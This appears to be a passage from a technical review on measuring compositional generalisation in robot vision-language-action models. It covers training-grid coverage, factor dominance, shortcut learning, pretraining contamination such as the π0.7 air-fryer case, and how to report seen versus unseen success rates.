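With six possible combinations, the gap levelled off at 7 to 14 points. With 16 or more, it was usually close to zero. Extra practice on each combination cannot explain this, because adding combinations to a training set of fixed size leaves fewer examples of each. It also does not seem necessary for both words to appear in many combinations. In the "cyan rubber" case, the gap is small even though every cyan block in training is metal. Perhaps the model learns from the other seven colours that colour and material vary independently.

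Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. Every pair with 16 or more combinations includes a colour, so colours may be easier to combine than sizes or materials. The diversity explanation also fits a result from an agent that acts. Hill and colleagues found that their agent handled new negations better after learning to negate more objects.

### Is a diagonal split fair?

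Because the cube and the plate always match in the diagonal cube task, the demonstrations fit several rules equally well.

| Rule | Training: "pick the blue cube and place it on the blue plate" | Test: "pick the blue cube and place it on the green plate" |
|---|---|---|
| The first colour word selects the cube, the second selects the plate | blue cube on blue plate | blue cube on green plate |
| The first colour word selects both | blue cube on blue plate | blue cube on blue plate |
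| The second colour word selects both | blue cube on blue plate | green cube on green plate |
| The second colour word selects the cube, the first selects the plate | blue cube on blue plate | green cube on blue plate |

Only an agent that follows the top rule passes the test, but nothing in the demonstrations favours that rule. Yang and colleagues show one real-robot attempt in which π0.5, after ordinary fine-tuning, received this test instruction and put the blue cube on the blue plate. This fits the rule that the first colour word selects both the cube and the plate. A demonstration of the blue cube going onto the green plate would contradict all three wrong rules, although a network could still learn it as an exception.

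Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it demands. Otherwise a failure may be due to a gap in the data that no model could have overcome. They work with logical relations between sentences and define fairness using a simple imaginary learner, which is given in advance how the parts of an input fit together and memorises the result of every step in training. A split is fair if this learner gets every test item right. In one example, training on four logical formulas is enough for four others, because the training formulas cover "if ... then" with every combination of true and false, and "not" with both truth values.

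By this standard, the diagonal is fair if the learner already uses the first colour word to select the cube and the second to select the plate, as separate choices. It then has to memorise four cubes and four plates, and all eight appear on the diagonal. If it has to discover each word's role from the demonstrations, the diagonal is not enough.

A defender of the diagonal can reply that words like "green" and "plate" had meanings before anyone recorded a demonstration, and that a person who had watched the four demonstrations would have no trouble with the test. A pretrained model has learned the same words from images and text, so the instruction should be enough to determine which rule is right.

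This is a good reply for VLAs, because someone who asks a robot for the green plate wants the green plate, whatever the demonstrations had in common. It is weak for an agent trained from scratch, which learns colour words only from its training episodes. Even for a VLA, the reply covers only part of the task. Pretraining can link "green plate" to part of an image, but fine-tuning has to link it to the place where this arm opens its gripper, and on the diagonal the cube's colour predicts that place just as well.

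CRAFT, the training method of Yang and colleagues, did well on the cube task using the same demonstrations, but it uses information that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. A vision-language model marks where picking ends and placing begins in each demonstration, and the method assumes that naming a different plate does not change how the robot should pick up the cube. This is close to giving Geiger and colleagues' learner labels that show which word belongs to which step.

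The diagonal is therefore a fair test of whether a fine-tuned VLA still acts according to the meanings of words, but poor evidence that a type of network cannot learn to recombine.

### Which part of the instruction wins?

*Scale Up Strategically* uses the ambiguity of diagonal training to measure which part of an instruction a model relies on. For each pair of properties, the researchers fine-tuned six robot models on 300 demonstrations in which the two properties always went together. In the test for colour and object type, for example, every cube in training was red and every cup was blue. They then gave the robot an impossible instruction, such as "grasp the red cup" when the table held only a red cube and a blue cup. The robot's choice shows whether it followed the colour (by going for the cube) or the object type (by going for the cup).

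Testing verbs requires a different scene because a verb doesn't identify an object. After training in which the robot always grasped spheres and pulled cars, the researchers told it to grasp a car that stood near a sphere of the same colour. If it grasped the sphere, it had chosen the object it was trained to grasp, and if it pulled the car, it had repeated the action it was trained to perform on cars.

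The Factor Dominance Rate (FDR) compares the two kinds of error:

FDR(f₁, f₂) = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ is the number of attempts in which the robot followed property f₁ and N₂ the number in which it followed f₂. Other outcomes do not count. For π0.5, the rate for colour against object type was 57.3 per cent, which means that the robot followed the colour about 79 times for every 21 times it followed the object type. A rate near zero means that neither property dominates.

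The table gives the rates for three of the six models in per cent. A positive number means that the property named first dominates.

| Pair | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, object type | 57.3 | 22.8 | 17.5 |
| Colour, place | 38.6 | 8.4 | 39.5 |
| Colour, verb | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Colour, size | 54.0 | 52.4 | 33.6 |
| Object type, place | −3.8 | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| Object type, verb | 9.2 | 25.3 | −16.0 |
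| Object type, size | 22.0 | 52.4 | 1.6 |
| Place, verb | 7.4 | 12.2 | −4.5 |
| Place, size | 7.9 | 11.0 | −19.8 |
| Verb, size | 26.3 | 25.1 | 4.5 |

To rank the properties, the researchers gave each one a point for every other property it beat by more than 5 percentage points. The order was broadly the same across models, with colour first, followed by object type, place, verb and size. The main exception was OpenVLA-OFT, where place came last. The researchers suggest that colour ranks first because image encoders capture it reliably, while size often depends on comparing objects.

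The ranking counts wins but not their margins, so it hides how close the verb came to colour. In five of the six models, colour led the verb by only 1 to 7 points. These results are close to ties, because each rate comes from 400 attempts and has a standard error of about 5 points even if every attempt counts. The verb ranks fourth because it usually lost to object type and place. The scoring adds some uncertainty because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the videos, and its labels matched human labels in 89 per cent of a small sample.

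### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

A team that cannot cover the whole grid has to choose which cells to demonstrate. Gao and colleagues compared the L, stair and diagonal patterns with choosing cells at random. Their robots receive a goal to reach instead of a sentence, and most of the dimensions describe the surroundings, such as the camera position or the texture of the table.

In simulation with two dimensions of ten values each, all three patterns often performed nearly as well as complete coverage, with 20 changes to the scene instead of 100. With five dimensions, only the stair pattern clearly beat random choice. The diagonal pattern probably did better here than in the cube task because these robots did not have to work out which word controls which step.

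Gao and colleagues trained a real robot to put a fork in a container. The task varied along five dimensions with four values each, giving 1,024 combinations, and they recorded 160 demonstrations from 16 of them (1.6 per cent). They then tested the robot on 90 combinations, each with two values that had not appeared together in those demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 59 of the 90 after training on the L pattern together with BridgeData V2, a large set of earlier robot demonstrations, and in 28 without the earlier data. When all 160 new demonstrations came from a single combination, it succeeded in 22, even with the earlier data. Good results therefore required both varied demonstrations and earlier robot data.

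Some pairs of dimensions were much harder than others. The robot succeeded with eight of nine new pairings of fork type and table texture but only two of nine pairings of fork position and table height. Position and height both change the grasp, so a new pairing can require a movement that the robot has never practised. Covering every pair equally would use demonstrations on textures that are needed more for heights.

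Gao and colleagues also took the robot to two new kitchens. These trials mix recombination with extrapolation because the countertops and lighting were new.

| Training pattern | Successes with earlier robot data | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stair | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| L | 24 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| One combination | 1 of 40 | not tested |

The stair pattern was better with the earlier data and worse without it, so the best pattern may depend on what the model has already learned. All 11 successes without the earlier data came from only one of the two kitchens.

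*Scale Up Strategically* uses its ranking to decide where to add demonstrations. The full column of the V pattern keeps the neglected property at one value while the dominant property varies. If a robot must put a coloured bun into one of four steamer baskets, for example, the demonstrations could put buns of all four colours into the first basket, so that colour no longer predicts the basket.

The researchers gave each pattern the same number of demonstrations and the same number of changes between combinations, adding random combinations where necessary. In simulation, V beat the better of L and random choice by 10 points on colour and object type and by 7 points on colour and place. When all five properties varied, V did better with 400 demonstrations than the other patterns did with 800. With a limit of 50 changes, training could include at most 51 different instructions, less than 1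 per cent of the 6,480.

With π0.5, V scored lower than random choice on verb and size, at 51 per cent against 68. It also had no advantage on colour and size. The researchers conclude that size is hard to learn from limited data whichever pattern a team uses. The wording may add to the difficulty, because "small", "smaller" and "smallest" can all describe the same cube.

On a real robot with GR00T N1.7, V had the highest success rate in every comparison. Each task had a 4×4 grid of instructions, and each success rate is a percentage of 48 attempts.

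| Task | Demonstrations | L | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bun in a steamer basket | 100 | 23 | 38 | 54 |
| Put a bun in a steamer basket | 200 | 38 | 48 | 65 |
| Add an ingredient to part of a pizza | 100 | 35 | 50 | 63 |
| Perform an action with a coloured cup | 100 | 38 | 48 | 67 |

These scores cover all 16 instructions, including the trained ones. V has two more training cells than L, before any random additions, so part of its lead may come from having fewer unseen instructions in the test. No experiment swapped the two properties in the V pattern, so it's also unclear how much of the gain comes from targeting the neglected property.

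With 100 demonstrations of the bun task, V beat complete coverage by a large margin. Complete coverage leaves about six demonstrations per cell, while V's nine cells can have about 11 each. When demonstrations are scarce, covering more cells can leave a robot with too little practice in any of them.

### When a large dataset is a set of separate blocks

Accidental correlations also occur in large robot datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of separately recorded datasets totaling more than a million episodes. They found little variety within each dataset and little visual overlap between datasets. When three models trained on the collection were told to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one dataset, they consistently tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from another.

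On a grid of camera views and instructions, such a collection forms separate blocks. Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly one property predicts the other when two equally large datasets share no values and the properties vary independently within each:

I = 4 / (C + 4).

Here I is the normalised mutual information, which is 1 if each property fully determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. C is the sum of the entropies of both properties in both datasets. Entropy measures variety in bits, and is 0 for a single value and 2 for four equally common values.

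If each dataset has one camera view and one instruction, C is 0 and I is 1, so the view fully determines the instruction. With four views and four instructions per dataset, C is 8 and I falls to a third. Training covers half of the grid in both cases (2 of 4 cells and 32 of 64), but the shortcut is much weaker in the larger blocks.

In experiments with LIBERO, models did better on new pairings of camera view and task when each block of training data contained more variety or the blocks were closer together. But variety helped only if view and task stayed independent. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera views from two to ten by giving every task its own view, which turned two blocks into a diagonal, one small VLA's success rate on new pairings fell to zero.

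They also fixed a diagonal training set in an experiment on a real robot. They first fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from view A and another filmed from view B, then added a third object filmed from both views.

| | First object | Second object | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **View A** | ● | ○ | ● |
| **View B** | ○ | ● | ● |

Success on the two pairings absent from training rose from 20 to 75 per cent. The model learned from the third object that the view does not determine the task. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised success to 55 per cent by adding software-generated images of each object from the other view to the training data. This improvement is weaker evidence of recombination because those images are artificial versions of the test pairings.

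### What to report about coverage

A report on a recombination test should give the number of values in each dimension, the number of possible combinations and the number of combinations in training. It should also show how the training combinations are arranged, since the same share, such as 22 or 50 per cent, can provide very different amounts of evidence. Printing the grid is the simplest way to do this. If the grid is too large, the report can list how many partners each held-out value has in training.

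| Test | Training cells | Share | Partners of the held-out values in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes and plates, Yang and colleagues | 4 of 16 | 25% | 1 plate per cube, 1 cube per plate |
| Objects and table regions, *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* | 15 of 25 | 60% | 3 regions per object |
| "Large rubber", Berlot-Attwell and colleagues | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 material for "large", 1 size for "rubber" |
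| "Cyan cylinder", Berlot-Attwell and colleagues | 23 of 24 | 96% | 2 shapes for "cyan", 7 colours for "cylinder" |

The report should also list any property that predicts another in training, including ones the instruction does not mention, such as the camera view. The number of demonstrations per cell shows whether the agent had enough practice with the trained combinations.

Readers need to know both the coverage by real data and the coverage after generated data are added to tell which tasks were still unseen at the time of the test. Pham and colleagues define coverage as the share of tasks with data in the training pool, and it rises from about 20 to nearly 55 per cent as their system adds generated data. The system decides which generated data to keep by trying out policies on the held-out tasks themselves.

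## Is a combination still unseen if the model was pretrained on vast data?

A grid of training cells covers only the data the tester knows about. When Zhang and colleagues instructed π0.5 to put the wine bottle on the stove, they could check that no fine-tuning demonstration showed this, but they could not check all the text, images and robot recordings used in pretraining. For a pretrained model, "unseen" can therefore mean three things, which the table illustrates with the instruction "put the red cup on the tray".

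| Claim | Where a red cup on a tray must not occur | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen in fine-tuning | the tester's own demonstrations | the tester |
| Unseen in all robot data | those demonstrations and all earlier robot recordings | the developer, or anyone if the recordings are public |
| Unseen in any data | all robot data and all text, images and videos | hardly anyone |

For everyday objects, the claim "unseen in any data" is almost always false, because the web has many examples of combinations such as a red cup on a tray. Most robot papers can support only "unseen in fine-tuning". *RoboQuest* (2026), for example, introduces ten tasks in which a robot must search, inspect and test things. Its evaluation uses kitchen styles and some puzzle configurations that are not in its released demonstrations. These are new to a policy trained only on those demonstrations, but a pretrained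 VLA's earlier training data may have included something similar.

Possible earlier exposure makes successes harder to interpret than failures. If π0.5's pretraining data included a blue cube being placed on a green plate, that should have helped it, so its low scores on unseen cube-and-plate pairs still show a weakness. A high score could come from recombination or from a pretraining recording of the same task.

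### Real words and invented words

The clearest measurements of this effect come from text tasks, which involve no scene or actions. Kim and colleagues (2022) used COGS, a test in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" might occur in training only as the subject of a sentence, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", and in the test as the object. For a model trained on COGS alone, this tests recombination. But they tested T5, a language model pretrained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, which almost certainly included sentences with "hedgehog" as the object.

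They replaced such words and fine-tuned T5 again. One version used nonsense strings such as "bahufowu", which they had confirmed were absent from the pretraining text. Another used new symbols, each with a new embedding. The table shows percentage accuracy. The middle column covers only test sentences that put a word in a new role, and the right-hand column new sentences that keep the word in its training role.

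| Controlled words | Whole test | Word in a new role | Word in its training role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83 | 96 | 97 |
| Nonsense strings, four kinds | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New symbols, random embeddings | 32 | 37 | 79 |
| New symbols, average of existing embeddings | 6 | 7 | 38 |

Accuracy on the whole test fell by 14 to 19 points with nonsense strings and by 51 points with the better kind of new symbol. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated how well pretrained models recombine words.

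The right-hand column makes the nonsense-string result harder to interpret. T5 did no better when a string kept its training role than when it took a new one, so its main difficulty seems to have been the strange words themselves. With new symbols, T5 clearly had trouble with recombination too. But a smaller T5 without any pretraining scored 75 per cent on the new-symbol test, while the fully pretrained version scored 28 per cent. Pretraining had made the model worse at handling such symbols, so the low score does not measure what T5 could do with real words if it had never seen them in the test roles.

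*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and found the same pattern. Replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining, so the new words are not harder for every model.

But pretraining probably also helps in ways other than exposing the model to the test words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on programming code, also improved scores on SCAN and COGS, although both tests are in English. Such data contain few English sentences that could reveal the answers.

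Tests with images have similar problems. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined a benchmark in which the model must choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. They used COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for CLIP's training data. The correct captions contained attribute-object pairs from COCO 79.8 per cent of the time, against 41.8 per cent for the swapped ones, so a model could often succeed by choosing the more familiar pair. Only 1.2 per cent of the test items contained no pair from COCO. When the researchers kept only items in which all or none of the pairs occurred in COCO, the ranking of the models changed.

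Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a model from scratch on data they control. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) uses this approach with small CLIP-style models and artificial scenes. CLIP did not generalise to unseen combinations, but the small models became nearly perfect on held-out objects when training covered enough of the other objects. This shows that this type of model can learn to recombine concepts, but not whether a particular pretrained model has learned to do so.

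### π0.7 and the air fryer

Physical Intelligence published π0.7, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, in April 2026. It was trained on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, recordings of earlier models performing tasks (including failures), public robot datasets, videos of people and material from the web. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested the model on several tasks for which they had not deliberately collected data, including loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They state that their robot data contained no episodes of the air fryer task, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in external datasets.

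The company then looked for the source of the model's knowledge. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that "after a lot of searching" the team found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer. The team also found data in DROID, a large public collection of Franka robot arm recordings. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the DROID clip shows the arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside.

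| Step of the test | Closest robot episode reported | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | Franka arm opens an air-fryer drawer | another robot |
| Pick up the sweet potato | none reported, but picking up objects is a common skill | |
| Put it into the air fryer | Franka arm puts a bottle into the drawer | another robot and object |
| Close the air fryer | robot pushes the basket in, in a home | another kitchen |

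The complete task may well be unseen in all robot data, but most of its steps are not.

π0.7's performance also depended on how much help it received. When the team gave it only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person coached it with one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer with the left hand". The coach chose the steps and their order, so a coached success shows that π0.7 can carry out several short instructions with an unfamiliar appliance, but not that it can work out how to use the appliance.

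Ai and colleagues later used the coaching episodes to train a second model that gives the instructions. With this model, the robot performed about as well as it had with a human coach, and nobody had to record new movements. But the whole system had by then trained on the test task, so this result is not zero-shot.

In some tests, π0.7 also received a generated image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which raised its scores on the coached tasks. The image generator was trained on web images and videos, so a search of the robot data alone would miss part of the system's training data.

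Ai and colleagues show the air-fryer results as a chart without exact values. The results are scored by progress, with one point for each of the four steps, so a robot that never closed the air fryer could still average 75 per cent. They report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90 per cent on seen tasks. The best-documented unseen pairing is folding a shirt with two UR5e industrial arms, on which the team had collected no laundry data. π0.7 succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten expert operators controlling the arms remotely, who had never folded shirts with them either, had a success rate of 80.6 per cent over 30 attempts.

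The wording of the task can also change the result. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup* that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and that this rose to 95 per cent after the team spent about half an hour refining the explanation of the task. The 5 per cent may greatly understate what the model could do, but the team reached 95 per cent by tuning the wording on the test task itself.

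### Recombination or reuse?

π0.7 may have combined skills from different recordings, such as opening a drawer, picking up food and following instructions about left and right hands. It may instead have already seen a close version of the task and reused it with a sweet potato in place of a bottle.

A robot policy can look skilful when it is reusing movements from its training data. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that a common type of policy, when trained on few demonstrations, finds the training image most similar to what the camera shows and repeats the movements that went with it. When the researchers showed such a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced a movement sequence from its training data.

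π0.7 cannot have simply replayed the DROID recording, because its robot has different arms. In the shirt test, it also gripped the cloth from straight above, while the operators who recorded the training data had often approached it at an angle. But a model could still take the plan of a task from one robot's recordings and adapt the movements to another. This would be recombination of a familiar task with a different robot and object, which is a narrower ability than working out how to use a new appliance.

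Two other tests provide better evidence against reuse. In the training data, robots put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and moved food from the fridge to the microwave. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse in both cases. The closest recordings show the wrong behaviour, so a model that copied them would fail. π0.7 did significantly better than the company's earlier models, although it needed the generated images to succeed at the microwave task.

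Another experiment is less decisive. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on unseen tasks dropped much more than when they removed a random 20%. This is consistent with π0.7 recombining varied skills, but the most varied data are also the most likely to contain a rare example close to one of the unseen tasks.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively determine which tasks are truly unseen, because a related skill may appear in the data under another label or as part of another task. They argue that "remixing" familiar skills is the essence of compositional generalisation anyway, and that the practical benefit is the same. That is true for a user with an air fryer, but whether a task was truly unseen matters a great deal to anyone predicting how the robot will handle an appliance with no close match in the data.

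### Searching the training data

The most direct remedy is to search the training data and report the closest example. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, automated this with a method called RADAR. It uses a VLA to turn the first image and the instruction of every training episode into an embedding, and then retrieves the episodes closest to the test task. A vision-language model compares these with the test and sorts it into one of three classes:

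- In-distribution: some episode matches the test in both appearance and the movements it requires.
- Visual generalisation: some episode shows the right movements, but the scene looks different.
- Behavioural generalisation: no episode shows the right movements.

In controlled experiments, RADAR with its most advanced vision-language model chose the right class 92.5 per cent of the time for picking and placing objects, 72.8 per cent for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2 per cent for folding a dress. Most errors involved small visual differences, such as a slightly rotated bag.

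The researchers also ran RADAR on more than a million demonstrations from one robot platform. It showed, for instance, that some tests labelled in-distribution had people in the background, unlike the retrieved training scenes. In the controlled experiments, RADAR found 80 to 90 per cent of the relevant episodes when it retrieved 5 to 10 per cent of the data. It is hard to say how many close examples it missed in the larger dataset, because it retrieved only 50 demonstrations per test, less than 0.01 per cent, and there were no correct labels to check against. RADAR also uses only the start of each episode, so it could easily miss an episode in which a robot closes an air fryer halfway through cleaning a kitchen.

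A search can therefore disprove, but not prove, that a combination is unseen. Text searches have the same weakness. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for differently worded equivalents of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every programming exercise in MBPP and for 76 per cent of the competition problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

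Even so, describing the closest known episode tells readers more than calling a combination "unseen". A report should also list overlaps that arise outside training. For example, *Body and Soul* (2026), which studies a program that supervises a robot policy, discloses that its researchers developed the program's rules on 72 episodes covering 47 of the 50 test tasks, and that ten of those episodes match scenes in the main evaluation.

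### New words, objects, scenes and test sets

The model cannot have read an invented word in any combination. But if a tester teaches a robot that a cup is a "dax", the robot may still draw on everything it knows about cups. The COGS results also show that a new word can itself cause problems, so the tester again needs control episodes that use the word in a familiar pairing.

An invented object gives more control. Suppose a tester makes an odd-shaped block, names it, and shows the robot lifting it but never pushing it. No data then pairs "push" with that block. The robot may still treat the block like a familiar object of similar shape, so success is only limited evidence that it can handle entirely unfamiliar things.

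A newly generated scene can still contain a combination of objects that the model saw in pretraining. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark in which a program generates every scene, partly because it is hard to guarantee that a test condition is absent from a dataset as large as DROID. No earlier recording can contain exactly these scenes, but earlier data may well contain the same pair of objects, such as an apple and a plate, in another scene.

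A private test set prevents developers from training on the test items themselves, but similar items can still be in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the half for which the model had seen no duplicates. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but the model scored close to chance there, so an improvement might not have shown. With only four duplicates per 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. If robot models behave the same way, results on a secret set of tasks built like LIBERO's would be weak evidence of how a model performs on other kinds of tasks.

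### Comparing models with different training

A tester who cannot inspect the pretraining data can run the model on the held-out combinations before fine-tuning it. If the model already succeeds, its later success is not evidence that it recombined the fine-tuning demonstrations. If it fails before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards, the demonstrations helped, but perhaps only by adapting the model to this arm and camera. Many VLAs cannot control an unfamiliar robot at all without fine-tuning, so a score of zero doesn't indicate which combinations they learned in pretraining.

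This kind of test is becoming easier for outsiders to run. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let users in a trial programme fine-tune its latest models on their own data. That access alone lets a tester establish only that a combination is unseen in fine-tuning.

Yagcioglu and colleagues also could not rule out exposure during pretraining in their kitchen-video test, but they compared the held-out split with a random one. Pretrained models did much better on the random split, so any such exposure had not made the held-out combinations as easy as the others.

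Another option is to compare two models that differ mainly in their pretraining. Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and a model with the same design and vision-language model but no robot pretraining. The scores are success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | No robot pretraining | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, trained tasks | 30.7 | 43.1 |
| One arm, unseen compositions | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Two arms, trained tasks | 43.8 | 45.9 |
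| Two arms, unseen compositions | 17.9 | 18.4 |

With one arm, robot pretraining added 10 points on unseen compositions and 12 on trained tasks. If π0 had already practised many of the unseen compositions during pretraining, the gain on those would probably have been larger than on trained tasks, so the gains more likely came from better general skill. The comparison cannot show the effect of web data, because both models started from the same vision-language model.

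Wilcox and colleagues also tested an agent without fine-tuning, in which the general-purpose model GPT-6.1-Sol controlled the two arms through software commands. It succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts at the tasks that the other models had trained on and 34.7 per cent at the unseen compositions. Since the agent had trained on neither set, the difference of 6.5 points suggests that the compositions are somewhat harder in themselves. π0.5 fell from 68.7 to 37.5 per cent on the same two sets, a drop of 31 points, probably mostly because its fine-tuning data left out the compositions. This estimate is rough, because the GPT agent was good at picking and placing but poor at passing objects from one arm to the other, and the two sets may not require these skills equally often.

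## Which numbers should be reported for seen and unseen conditions?

Wilcox and colleagues scored trained tasks and unseen compositions separately, which made it possible to compare π0.5 with the GPT agent. They also reported separate scores for new locations, new examples of a familiar object type, and object types absent from training. Results for an instruction-following agent should have at least four rows: the training contexts, new episodes of cells seen in training, unseen combinations, and out-of-range values.

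The example below uses invented figures. A robot arm with four objects in front of it receives instructions such as "pick up the red cup". It trained on 12 of the 16 combinations of four colours and four object types, at distances of 30 to 50 centimetres. Each row covers 200 episodes, and all figures are percentages.

| Condition (invented example) | Success | Approached the named object | Finished once there | Grasped any object | Success without an instruction | Human operator's success |
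|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training contexts: scenes from the demonstrations | 96 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 25 | 99 |
| New episodes: trained combinations, new arrangements | 92 | 95 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 98 |
| Unseen combinations: the other four, at 30–50 cm | 48 | 50 | 96 | 95 | 24 | 97 |
| Out of range: trained combinations at 60 cm | 48 | 96 | 50 | 50 | 12 | 60 |

The drop from 96 to 92 per cent shows how much the robot depends on the exact scenes in its demonstrations. New episodes are the right baseline for the two lower rows, because each row differs from them in only one respect. Results for unseen combinations at 60 centimetres would need a fifth row.

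### The generalisation gap

For the invented robot's unseen combinations, the generalisation gap (training score minus test score) is 92 − 48 = 44 points. Replacing the 92 with the score on replayed training scenes would add 4 points unrelated to recombination.

A small gap between seen and unseen success rates is not always a good sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. A policy that succeeds in 60 per cent of seen episodes and 55 per cent of unseen ones has a gap of 5 points. One that succeeds in 98 per cent and 70 per cent has a gap of 28 points, but it is better under both conditions. A designer could also shrink the gap by making a policy worse at its training tasks.

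The gap also depends on how hard the test tasks are. In the single-arm tests by Wilcox and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8 per cent of episodes on 70 trained tasks and 68.6 per cent on ten tasks with the target objects in an untrained half of the table. The gap is therefore −5.8 points, probably because the ten tasks are easier than the average trained task. When the researchers compared only tasks that had a trained counterpart, success was generally lower in the new locations.

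Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by their test performance on a specific kind of problem and using the gap as a secondary measure. The gap can break a tie between agents with similar test scores, and it can help someone who cares more about avoiding an unexpected drop in performance than about the highest average. They reason that benchmark tasks are often very different from the agent's eventual job, where a policy with a small gap may be more predictable. This assumes that the gap on the benchmark resembles the gap on the job.

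### Correcting for chance

An agent that chooses between two objects at random succeeds half the time, so a score of 60 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The retained share takes this into account:

retained share = (OOD score − chance) / (ID score − chance),

where OOD and ID refer to the held-out and training conditions. A value of 1 means that the agent lost nothing, 0 means that it fell to chance, and a negative value means that it did worse than chance.

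In the negation test by Hill and colleagues, chance is 0.5. With 100 negated words in training, their agent scored 0.91 on trained negations and 0.78 on held-out ones. The retained share of the above-chance score is (0.78 − 0.5) / (0.91 − 0.5) = 0.28 / 0.41, or about 0.68. Dividing 0.78 by 0.91 without subtracting chance would give 0.86.

| Negated words in training | Trained | Held-out | Held-out ÷ trained | Retained share |
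|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The retained share becomes unstable when the training score is close to chance. In the hard mode, where chance is 20 per cent, the weaker Doom agent of Chaplot and colleagues scored 24 per cent on trained instructions and 12 per cent on held-out ones. Its retained share would be (12 − 20) / (24 − 20) = −2, which mostly reflects how little the agent had learned.

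Like the gap, the retained share can make a worse policy look better. If chance is zero, the policy that scores 60 on seen conditions and 55 on unseen ones retains 0.92, while the one that scores 98 and 70 retains 0.71. Papers should therefore always report the test score beside the retained share.

A robot that can grasp but ignores the instruction is a better measure of chance than random motor commands, which would hardly ever pick up anything. With four objects on the table, this baseline would choose the right one in 25 per cent of episodes and succeed slightly less often, since some grasps fail. At 60 centimetres, where the invented robot fails half its grasps, the baseline would succeed in only about 12 per cent of episodes.

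### How a single average misleads

Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 in 500 trials of original tasks and 800 trials of tasks with one change. It succeeded in 470 of the original trials (94.0 per cent) and 312 of the changed ones (39.0 per cent). Pooling all 1,300 trials gives a success rate of 60.2 per cent, which describes neither kind of task. With 800 original and 500 changed trials, the same success rates on each kind of task would have given a pooled rate of 72.8 per cent.

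The researchers report the separate scores as well as the pooled one, all as percentages, so readers can see what the pooled score alone would hide.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 39.0 | 60.2 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 81.4 | 41.4 | 56.8 |
| APT | 91.4 | 24.4 | 50.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 20.6 | 50.2 |

APT and X-VLA had the same pooled score, although APT did better on the changed tasks and X-VLA on the original ones. CAG, which exaggerates the instruction's influence, slightly improved π0.5 on the changed tasks but lowered its pooled score.

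A score that covers only unseen conditions can also combine different kinds of test. Zhang and colleagues group 100 real-robot trials together as a test of composition, and π0.5 succeeded in 15 of them. It succeeded in 7 of the 80 trials that recombined familiar things in new pairings (9 per cent) and in 8 of the 20 trials that required extrapolation to an unseen object (40 per cent).

Guo and colleagues divide their tests by what changes. Across their four types of scene, π0.5 completed about 90 per cent of tasks under training conditions, 50 per cent when the layout changed, 27 per cent when the instruction recombined familiar words, and 23 per cent when both changed. But they also average these results, which gives π0.5 an overall score of 47.3 per cent.

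The weighting used to average scores can change a ranking. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve robot models on 48 simulated scenes in six families of unequal size. LingBot-VA led X-WAM by 38.3 to 37.3 per cent when every family counted equally, but X-WAM led by 40.3 to 39.9 per cent when every episode counted equally.

### Wrong target or poor execution?

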